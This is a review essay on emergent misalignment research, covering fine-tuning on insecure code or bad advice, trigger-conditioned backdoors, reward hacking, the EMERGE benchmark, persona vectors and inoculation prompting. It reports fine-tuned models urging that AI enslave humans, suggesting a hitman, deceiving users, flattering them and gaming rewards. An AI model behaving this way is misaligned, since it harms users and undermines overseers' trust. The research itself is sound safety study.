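*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose first results appeared in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment to warn the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines that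 might make them woozy, suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

To measure the change, the researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. Among coherent answers, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's were misaligned, and none of the original GPT-4o's were. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20 percent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users.

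Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since only the reason for writing the code differed, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples is what spreads. That intent is to sabotage when the model slips a flaw into a customer's program, but to help when it gives a teacher the same code.

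For the third comparison, the researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Training in one kind of bad behaviour therefore did not reliably produce the other, even though the two sound closely related.

A model that passes the eight questions may still be misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word.

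### Other models and other training data

The original experiment produced the most misalignment in the strongest models. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for GPT-4o and almost never for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on the training that turns a base model into a chat model. But the base model answered every question with code, which made it hard to separate misaligned answers from the insecure code it had learned to write.

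Many kinds of data besides insecure code have this effect. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40 percent after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Even number sequences can have this effect. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. The numbers often included some with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The copy gave misaligned answers, mostly when the researchers phrased the test questions like the training data.

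The mix of training examples also matters. In a study that Betley and colleagues summarise, at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. This may be because a model trained only on bad medical advice can partly learn to give bad advice about medicine specifically, whereas training on several subjects makes such a narrow lesson less likely.

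When Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen model on either secure or insecure code, its probability of choosing misaligned answers shifted quickly at first in both cases, so some of the early change is drift unrelated to the code's security. The two versions separated only after about 40 steps. By then the insecure version had begun to learn its coding task but was still improving, so stopping early would not neatly keep the skill while avoiding the misalignment.

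Models can also learn bad behaviour without any bad examples. In reward hacking, also called reward gaming, a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as a systemic weakness of training by reward. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reward hacking led to wider misconduct. Taylor and colleagues found this after teaching models to game harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in production training, which developers use for models they release. The second result is more worrying in practice. Developers can check example answers for sabotage before using them, but in training by reward the model may discover a trick that nobody anticipated,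 and the grader then reinforces it.

### Which bad behaviours increase together?

A single misalignment rate cannot show whether the spread is coherent, because a model that lies and a model that insults people can have the same rate. Domingues and colleagues therefore built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately on 3,202 test items.

They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, including insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers in mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same models on good answers, in almost every case to the same questions. They also removed test questions on the subject of the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as spread. Because some behaviours were already common before training, they measured each change as a share of the room left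 for it to increase:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 70 to 82 percent, for example, the shift is 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour.

The table gives the average shifts. The last column shows how closely each behaviour followed the average of all behaviours, after the researchers subtracted the typical effect of each set of examples.

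| Behaviour | Shift after bad examples | Shift after matched good examples | Correlation with the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.65 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts) | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.90 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.91 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.80 |
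| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.74 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.59 |

All eight behaviours increased after training on bad examples, and almost none did after training on good ones. Drift from fine-tuning itself would have appeared in both cases, so these results pass the baseline test more convincingly than most of the evidence on models. One exception was Mistral's Ministral 3, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. This suggests that some of the effect of insecure code on this model comes from training on code in general.

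The direction test is harder to apply because all eight behaviours are bad, so the benchmark includes none that should fall or stay the same under a theory of related values. Sycophancy and anti-human sentiment come closest to conflicting, because we might not expect a model that thinks AI should replace human oversight to flatter its users. Both increased, which fits a general decline in conduct better than consistent hostility to people.

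Domingues and colleagues found that a single shared dimension accounts for 77.5 percent of the variation in the shifts. Some of this reflects how much each model changes. After the researchers subtracted the typical effect of each set of examples, most of the remaining variation came from very large differences between the eight models. A model that shifts a lot on one behaviour tends to shift a lot on the others, but this is only a correlation.

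Deception and help with weapons followed the shared pattern least. After training on wrong answers in mathematics, for instance, deception rose by 0.31, although the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment. But the judge models also scored these two behaviours least reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a human rater and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement averaged about 0.6 across all behaviours, but only about 0.4 for deception and 0.3 for weapons. Those figures are rough because they rest on a few dozen answers at most. Noisy scores weaken correlations, so the two behaviours may be less independent than they seem.

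Sometimes even a single behaviour changed only in part. On three standard tests of sycophancy, the models became more likely to tailor their political answers to the user's views (a shift of 0.248) and to agree with a user's false statement (0.125), but no more likely to back down when a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" (0.005).

The differences between kinds of bad behaviour are large enough to matter to a developer. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. The models in a typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, four times what measurement error would produce. The misalignment rate tracks the total amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84, but is a poor predictor of what the model will do.

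### Are stronger models more affected?

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says there is very consistent evidence that larger and more capable models are more affected. It argues that inferring a malicious purpose from examples takes fairly advanced reasoning, which weak models lack. The benchmark results do not support this.

| Model | Release | Average shift after bad examples |
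|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14B | December 2025 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | December 2024 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3, 8B | April 2025 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | March 2025 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | March 2025 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3, 32B | April 2025 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | April 2026 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | August 2026 | 0.001 |

The smaller Qwen3 model shifted more than the larger one, and the two newest models shifted least. Newer models may be more robust because of how they were trained, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. Gemma 4 still became considerably more deceptive (0.425). Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which left much of the model unchanged. More thorough training might change it more. At the other extreme, Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may come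 from that loss.

### Why are some questions affected more than others?

A misaligned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a fine-tuned model could score 73 out of 100 for harmlessness on one question and 99 on another. They looked for the reason in the training process, the model before fine-tuning, and the training questions.

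How much the models changed overall depended on the training process. In most cases, the better a model had learned its bad examples, the more harmful its other answers became. The researchers tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down training on risky financial advice, hoping one would teach a model to give such advice without making its other answers harmful. None did so to a meaningful degree.

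Questions that got more harmful answers from the base model also tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, but the correlation was only about 0.3. The activations that a question produced before any bad training were a better predictor, and predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in later scores. So even before the bad training, the model represents some questions in a way that makes them more likely to get harmful answers afterwards.

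The third part of the explanation is how much a test question has in common with the training questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared the activations that the two sets of questions produced before fine-tuning, then measured how those activations changed. The more a test question's initial activations overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similar the changes were. This overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in similarity in a middle layer, but only 26 percent in the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained about 3 percent in the middle layer. These results concern activations rather than how harmful the answers were, and they come from a single family of models.

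It does fit what Betley and colleagues saw in the models' answers. When they asked their usual questions but required answers in the form of Python code, models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had given none to the plain questions. Bad behaviour therefore does seem to spread less to questions that are less like those in training, but two questions can be alike because they share a format, even if they concern unrelated values. The Schwartz circle instead describes distance between values.

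Training on good examples sometimes caused misalignment too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained one version of their models on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on the website Stack Exchange, and another on the most downvoted. Both versions became broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had the larger effect. In the benchmark, by contrast, matched good answers had almost no effect. Human forum posts may cause more drift because they are less like a chat model's usual answers.

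### Predicting the spread from one topic to another

How much a bad behaviour spreads from one topic to another follows a simple rule. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on topics such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY repairs. They also trained the models to be sycophantic about law or medicine and tested them on other subjects. They varied the settings widely, so the models learned the behaviour to very different degrees.

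To compare rates inside and outside the training topic, the researchers used the probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 16 percent into −1, and it stretches out the two ends of the scale. After this conversion, the results for each pair of topics fall close to a straight line:

probit(rate outside the training topic) = α + β × probit(rate inside the training topic)

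Here α sets the height of the line and β its slope. A smaller slope means the bad behaviour increases more slowly outside the training topic as the model learns it within that topic. For medical advice and DIY, one line fitted the results of all five models well (R² = 0.97).

The slope also depends on which layers the researchers trained. When they changed only the first three layers, the slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63. When they changed only the last three, it was 0.37. To see what this means in percentages, suppose that in both cases a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time gives unsafe DIY advice 20 percent of the time. The probit of 50 percent is 0, so α must be the probit of 20 percent, which is −0.84. A rate of 90 percent for medicine has a probit of 1.28. With the first three layers, the prediction for DIY is

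−0.84 + 0.63 × 1.28 = −0.03

which converts back to 49 percent. With the last three layers it is −0.84 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.37, or 36 percent.

| Unsafe medical advice | Predicted unsafe DIY advice, first three layers trained | Predicted unsafe DIY advice, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 49% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% | 47% |

The slopes are measured, but the 20 percent is assumed for the example. The table illustrates why training only later layers helps mainly when the model has learned the bad behaviour well. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they directly compared pairs of models that gave unsafe advice equally often on the training topic. Across all comparisons, the model with only later layers trained gave unsafe advice on other topics only about 2 percentage points less often. Where both models gave unsafe advice at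 least half the time on the training topic, the typical difference was 28 points.

Ordinary ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights or training only a small set of added weights, left the slope almost unchanged. These methods reduce the spread mostly by making the model learn less of everything. The layer effect also appeared when the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so it is not limited to bad behaviour. It did not appear when they used steering vectors at different layers.

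Sycophancy transferred almost completely. Its rate outside the trained topic was close to its rate inside, whichever layers the researchers trained, so a model that was sycophantic about law 90 percent of the time would be sycophantic about finance about 90 percent of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice. A simpler explanation is that the model may have treated all the topics as one task. In their sample questions, a user gives a name, states a belief and waits for approval, and the questions for every topic come from the same collection. In the benchmark, where the tests of sycophancy looked quite different from most of the training data, sycophancy was among the behaviours that increased least.

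Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well the line predicts a new model by fitting it to four models and using it on the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but some predictions were much worse. For unsafe advice about sports and medicine, OLMo 3's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

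The rates also depend on the instructions given to the judge. Using the researchers' own instructions, the judge labelled 25 percent of more than half a million answers about medicine and DIY as unsafe. Using the stricter instructions from the original insecure-code experiment, it labelled 4 percent as misaligned. The straight line appeared with either set of instructions, but it describes how one behaviour carries over to new topics. A model that gives unsafe advice about cooking as well as medicine has not necessarily become more deceptive or more hostile to people.

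### Does good conduct spread as readily?

Good conduct can also spread from a narrow set of examples, at least in a model that starts out unsafe. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Mistral 7B that tried to help with anything and gave unsafe responses to more than 90 percent of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests in the narrow training sets all concerned either harassment or illegal acts, while those in the broad sets covered many categories, including weapons and misinformation.

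The narrow versions became much safer in general, including in categories the researchers had removed from their training data. Even the worst of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The spread was substantial but incomplete, since the broad versions were safer still.

Perhaps only the habit of refusing spread. The safety test counts a refusal as safe, and a model that has learned to refuse requests for help with harassment may also refuse other suspicious requests without any wider change in its values. Del Pinal and colleagues have some evidence that this explanation is too simple. They wrote the safe responses according to one of four sets of principles: judging actions by their consequences, following strict moral rules, aiming at virtue, or putting the AI under human authority. They then asked the models whether they would endorse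 various ethical statements.

Training on the consequence-based responses made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about absolute rules. Training on the rule-based responses did the opposite. The narrow versions showed the same pattern, though it was weaker for consequences. This passes a simple direction test, because agreement with one view rose as agreement with its rival fell. But the training responses may have stated their principles openly, in which case the models only had to repeat them. The results for the principles of obedience were less clear, partly because the broad version of that model hedged so much.

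No experiment has directly compared how far good and bad behaviour spread. The 56-point improvement and GPT-4o's 20-point decline are hard to compare because the models, questions and starting points all differ. A model that behaves badly 90 percent of the time has far more room to improve than one that already behaves well.

The matched good examples in the benchmark give a fairer comparison, because the models, test questions and amount of training were similar. Training on the good examples reduced deception by 0.114, while training on the bad ones raised it by 0.429. The good examples did not reduce hallucination or sycophancy, although most of the models had much room to improve on both. Bad conduct therefore spread more readily than good in these already trained chat models. One reason may be that the good answers resembled what the models would have said anyway, and so taught them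 little.

Good examples seem to work better as a remedy. Betley and colleagues report that further training on fairly few harmless examples notably reduces emergent misalignment, even when the examples come from a different subject. Good conduct may spread easily once there is misalignment to correct, or the bad training may have weakened the model's earlier habits without erasing them.

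## Why does training in one thing change so much else in a model?

Researchers have three main explanations for the wide effects of narrow training. Training may make a model favour a character who would behave as the examples do. It may change an internal direction that many behaviours share. Or, when developers train by reward, the high-scoring answers may happen to show a second trait. Each explanation fits part of the evidence, but none yet predicts side effects accurately.

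### Inferring a character from its behaviour

The character explanation comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including speeches, forum arguments and dialogue in novels. To do this well, it has to represent the speakers and their beliefs, aims and habits. According to Marks and colleagues, the later training that turns the model into an assistant mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already produce.

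Each training example then works as evidence about who the assistant is. Characters who would probably have given the answer in the example become more likely, and the rest less likely. Suppose a model starts out treating the assistant as almost certainly competent and honest, then trains on code in which the assistant has hidden a security flaw. The table shows how Bayes' rule would update the probabilities, using invented numbers.

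| Character | Chance of hiding a flaw | Probability before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 2% | 98% | 60% | 4% |
| Careless | 40% | 1% | 12% | 16% |
| Malicious | 90% | 1% | 28% | 80% |

A malicious character also gives bad advice about medicine and marriage, so the model's answers on those subjects get worse too. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, and it takes far more than two examples, but if the explanation is right, the results should look similar.

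It accounts for some odd cases that *The Persona Selection Model* collects. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lived when there were 38 states, even though the names have no logical bearing on the number. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one from the first film when told it was 1984.

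Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, which researchers make by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and found that prompts and training both shift a model along these vectors. Another team found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen something the model had already learned from ordinary text.

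Some of this learning happens very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) made persona vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo 3, an open model, during its initial training on text. Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22 percent of that training, and early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Traits developed at different speeds, with the vector for evil reaching full strength early and the one for humour barely working even at the end. These results show that later training can draw on existing traits, although each vector represents a single trait rather than a whole character.

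Other work suggests that the characters a model can play differ in only a few ways. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared their activations. Four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles in a Gemma model, eight in a Qwen model and 19 in a Llama model. If a few dimensions separate most characters, it is hard to move a model along one of them without changing several traits at once.

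### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training examples have side effects because of what they imply about the assistant, changing the examples' context should change those effects. In inoculation prompting, developers change the context by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. They remove the request after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the method on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

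They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three kinds of training data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases the instruction greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, an instruction that described the hidden errors also worked, but a nearly identical one that mentioned only writing code did not.

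The character explanation can account for this. If the instruction asks for a security flaw, an honest assistant is about as likely to write one as a malicious assistant, so the example favours neither. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. The same reasoning would also explain Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user had requested the code for a class.

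But Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need characters. When an instruction already makes the model show a trait, the examples are less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This also explains the Spanish experiment. They also taught a small model that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations, which suggests that an instruction has to bring out a trait to block it. Both explanations predict this result, so the success of inoculation doesn't favour either one.

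Neither fits easily with the finding that inoculated models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt told them that they write insecure code. The models had never seen that prompt in training, and it does not ask for anything malicious outside programming. Inoculation therefore makes the bad behaviour less common but does not remove it.

### Trouble for the character explanation

In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of training a trait depended heavily on the training method. Fine-tuning and reward training for the same trait produced spillover that correlated at only 0.42. Putting sample answers in the prompt predicted the side effects of fine-tuning fairly well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67), but hardly at all in the chat version (0.16). If training simply selects a character, the method shouldn't matter much. The researchers conclude that the persona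 selection model is right about the general direction but doesn't explain the influence of the training method.

Persona selection did not clearly improve Claude Opus 5.5's predictions either, and neither did the other seven theories of spillover that the researchers gave it.

A defender of the character explanation could reasonably reply that different methods provide different evidence, since only example answers carry another writer's style. But this makes the theory less useful. To use it, a developer would need to know in advance which character a set of answers implies, and researchers explained most of the striking examples only afterwards.

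Another difficulty is that misaligned models are more harmful on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on narrow sets of bad examples, in 12 combinations of model and data, and tested the fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real users. They also measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure somewhat overstates how predictable individual answers are, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result.

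Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 with the evil prompt. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona. But with the evil prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so at least one prompted model followed the same pattern as the fine-tuned model.

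The results are evidence against a wholesale change of character. They are weaker evidence against the theory as Marks and colleagues state it, because their version allows the assistant's character to vary with context. A model could come to represent the assistant as someone who misleads people seeking advice but otherwise behaves normally. However, this flexibility makes the theory compatible with almost any pattern of spread.

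Character inference doesn't explain every effect of training, because some effects depend on features of the data that reveal little about character, such as the length of the answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but much of the apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

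### One direction behind many behaviours

A second explanation concerns what is easiest for a model to learn. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to give bad advice in general, and either would fit the training examples. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models usually learn the general solution.

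To compare the narrow and general solutions, the researchers first had to produce a narrow one. They added a penalty during training whenever the model's answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. They then compared the two solutions on efficiency, which is how well a solution fits the training examples for a change of a given size, and stability, which is how well it keeps that fit when disturbed slightly. The general solution did better on both measures, so ordinary training is unlikely to find the narrow one, even though it exists.

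A narrow solution probably has to produce bad advice, recognise which questions are medical, and leave the model's other answers unchanged. The general solution can be much simpler. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning a small set of added weights can amount to adding the same vector to the model's activations every time. If that vector points along an existing persona vector, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering. They also report that training reduces errors faster by moving the model along such a vector than by teaching it a narrow behaviour from scratch.

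Without such a penalty, none of the learning schedules that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried led to a narrower solution. The apparent advantage of some schedules shrank steadily as they used more test questions, so it was probably noise.

A shared direction is a common cause, like the political party in the earlier railway example, but fine-tuning can change the direction itself, which changes everything that depends on it.

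The main doubt is whether there is one such direction or several. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different bad examples and found them very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. But much of that training data consisted of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
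|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Bad medical advice and unusual tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Bad medical advice and unusual tastes written as code | −0.12 |

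The directions are alike when the training data share a format, even if one set contains dangerous medical advice and the other only praise for bad music. They can be unrelated when the formats differ. Format also affects how much misalignment appears. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

Because the directions differ, a developer who tried to repair one model by removing a direction found in another could make it worse. The OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent.

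Hunter and colleagues also found only a loose match between behaviour and internal directions. In an earlier version of their experiment, the traits fell into six clusters based on which ones changed together. Only one cluster, empathy, reappeared in the changes to the model's activations more clearly than expected by chance. The efficiency argument may still be right, since a model could have several general directions, each covering similar requests. But then a developer who knows that training follows a general direction still wouldn't know which one, or what else will change with it.

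### Traits that rise with the reward

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) argues that training by reward changes models in a similar way. A trait hitchhikes when the reward doesn't target it, but training still makes it more or less common by changing which answers are likely.

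They describe this with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe natural selection. For each possible answer, they define

reweighting = probability after training ÷ probability before training

The average level of a trait then changes by

change in trait = covariance of reweighting and trait + average of (reweighting × change in the answer's own trait score)

The covariance measures whether the answers that show the trait are also the ones that training makes more likely. The last term measures how training changes the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits that researchers measure in a model's activations, since training may change how the model represents them.

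Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, and two of them are sycophantic.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Reweighting | Sycophantic (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Sycophancy rises from 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The covariance is the average of reweighting times trait, minus the product of their two averages:

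(1.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) ÷ 4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

This always matches the rise exactly. Multiplying each answer's old probability by its reweighting gives its new probability, so the average of reweighting times trait is the new level of the trait. The average reweighting is always 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after training, so the second part of the sum is the old level.

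Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy in a very small Qwen model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. In different versions, the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. After training, they showed the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed its answer.

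| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model could have learned the arithmetic instead, since it got 99 percent of the questions right when trained without suggestions. The change in sycophancy the researchers calculated from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on average.

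The equation is true by definition, so the close match shows that the researchers estimated its terms accurately, not that selection is the right explanation. The experiment's main finding is that a reward for correct answers alone can make a model sycophantic. The comparison with the foxes' ears is imperfect, because floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tamer, whereas following a suggestion that is right 90 percent of the time is a good way to earn the reward.

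In another experiment, which comes closer to true hitchhiking, researchers trained a larger Qwen model on arithmetic word problems and followed 15 of its internal features. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became stronger, and those more active in wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore indicated the direction of its change, but not how large the change would be or how it would unfold.

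Soubki and colleagues say that the equation explains changes after the fact but does not predict them. Runs with the same reward and equally reliable suggestions sometimes ended with opposite habits, so predicting the outcome would require knowing how the covariance develops during training.

The equation also doesn't explain why training on arithmetic should reweight answers about medicine. It only relates a change in a trait to the reweighting of answers. The researchers suggest hitchhiking as a cause of emergent misalignment, but they didn't test this. Selection can only increase a trait that some answers already show, and Betley and colleagues saw no misaligned answers from GPT-4o before they trained it on insecure code. But such answers could have been too rare to appear in the tests.

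Selection may help explain why side effects are more symmetrical in reward training than in fine-tuning. If rewarding trait A favours answers in proportion to how strongly they show A, trait B changes in line with the covariance of A and B, and rewarding B changes A in line with the same covariance. This explanation can only roughly fit the results of Hunter and colleagues, because they measured each trait with different questions.

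### Real correlations or beliefs about people?

A model presumably learns the links between its traits from text, which mostly records how people describe one another. It could therefore learn which traits actually occur together in people, or which ones people believe occur together. If most writers assume that cheerful people are generous, a model could link the two traits even if cheerful people give no more than anyone else. Psychologists call these shared assumptions implicit personality theory.

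In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), Geng, Abend and colleagues compared such impressions with a model's internal representations. The human data came from an online quiz in which more than three million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as related if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. For the model, they had a version of Qwen2.5-7B respond to everyday situations as a character at one end of a scale and then at the other. The average difference in activations between the two gave a vector for each of 385 traits.

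Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, the relations in the model closely matched those in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed near-synonyms, which could inflate it. Two dimensions explained 59 percent of the variation between the model's trait vectors. One runs from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and the other from cold to warm. In the 1960s, psychologists had found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another.

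Part of the match comes from naming characters from the same quiz in the prompts, for example by telling the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. The model's vectors could therefore include whatever else it had learned about Baelish. In a comparison on 220 traits, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64 without the names. That is still a strong match, but it comes from a single model, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on these relations when it writes or learns.

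The study's human data measure people's impressions of how traits go together, not people's actual dispositions. The study therefore shows that a model's traits are arranged much as people imagine them, but it doesn't show that those impressions are wrong. Where the impressions are accurate, we would predict the same results whether the model's traits follow impressions or actual dispositions.

The influence of stories is easiest to separate from that of human correlations when the character is an AI, because a model has plenty of stories about AI to learn from but no human correlations. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model named making paperclips as its goal, which no developer would have rewarded but which is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. They also cite an experiment in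 which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to a model's initial training text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it worse. Since the researchers changed the text themselves, this is direct evidence that what people write about a kind of character can shape a model's behavior.

If models learn impressions, Hunter and colleagues may have used the wrong human data when they based their forecast on trait correlations. Ratings of characters might predict side effects better. But such impressions, like trait correlations, are symmetrical, and many side effects of fine-tuning are not, so the ratings would not solve every problem.

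## Can the human and the model results be compared?

The human and model results can be compared only with care. Average spillover was −1.7 percent of the target effect among Coppock and Green's readers and 27 percent among Hunter and colleagues' models. This gap may not mean that changes spread much further in models, because the two teams calculated the percentages differently and fine-tuning changes a model far more than one article changes a reader.

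### Signed and absolute spillover

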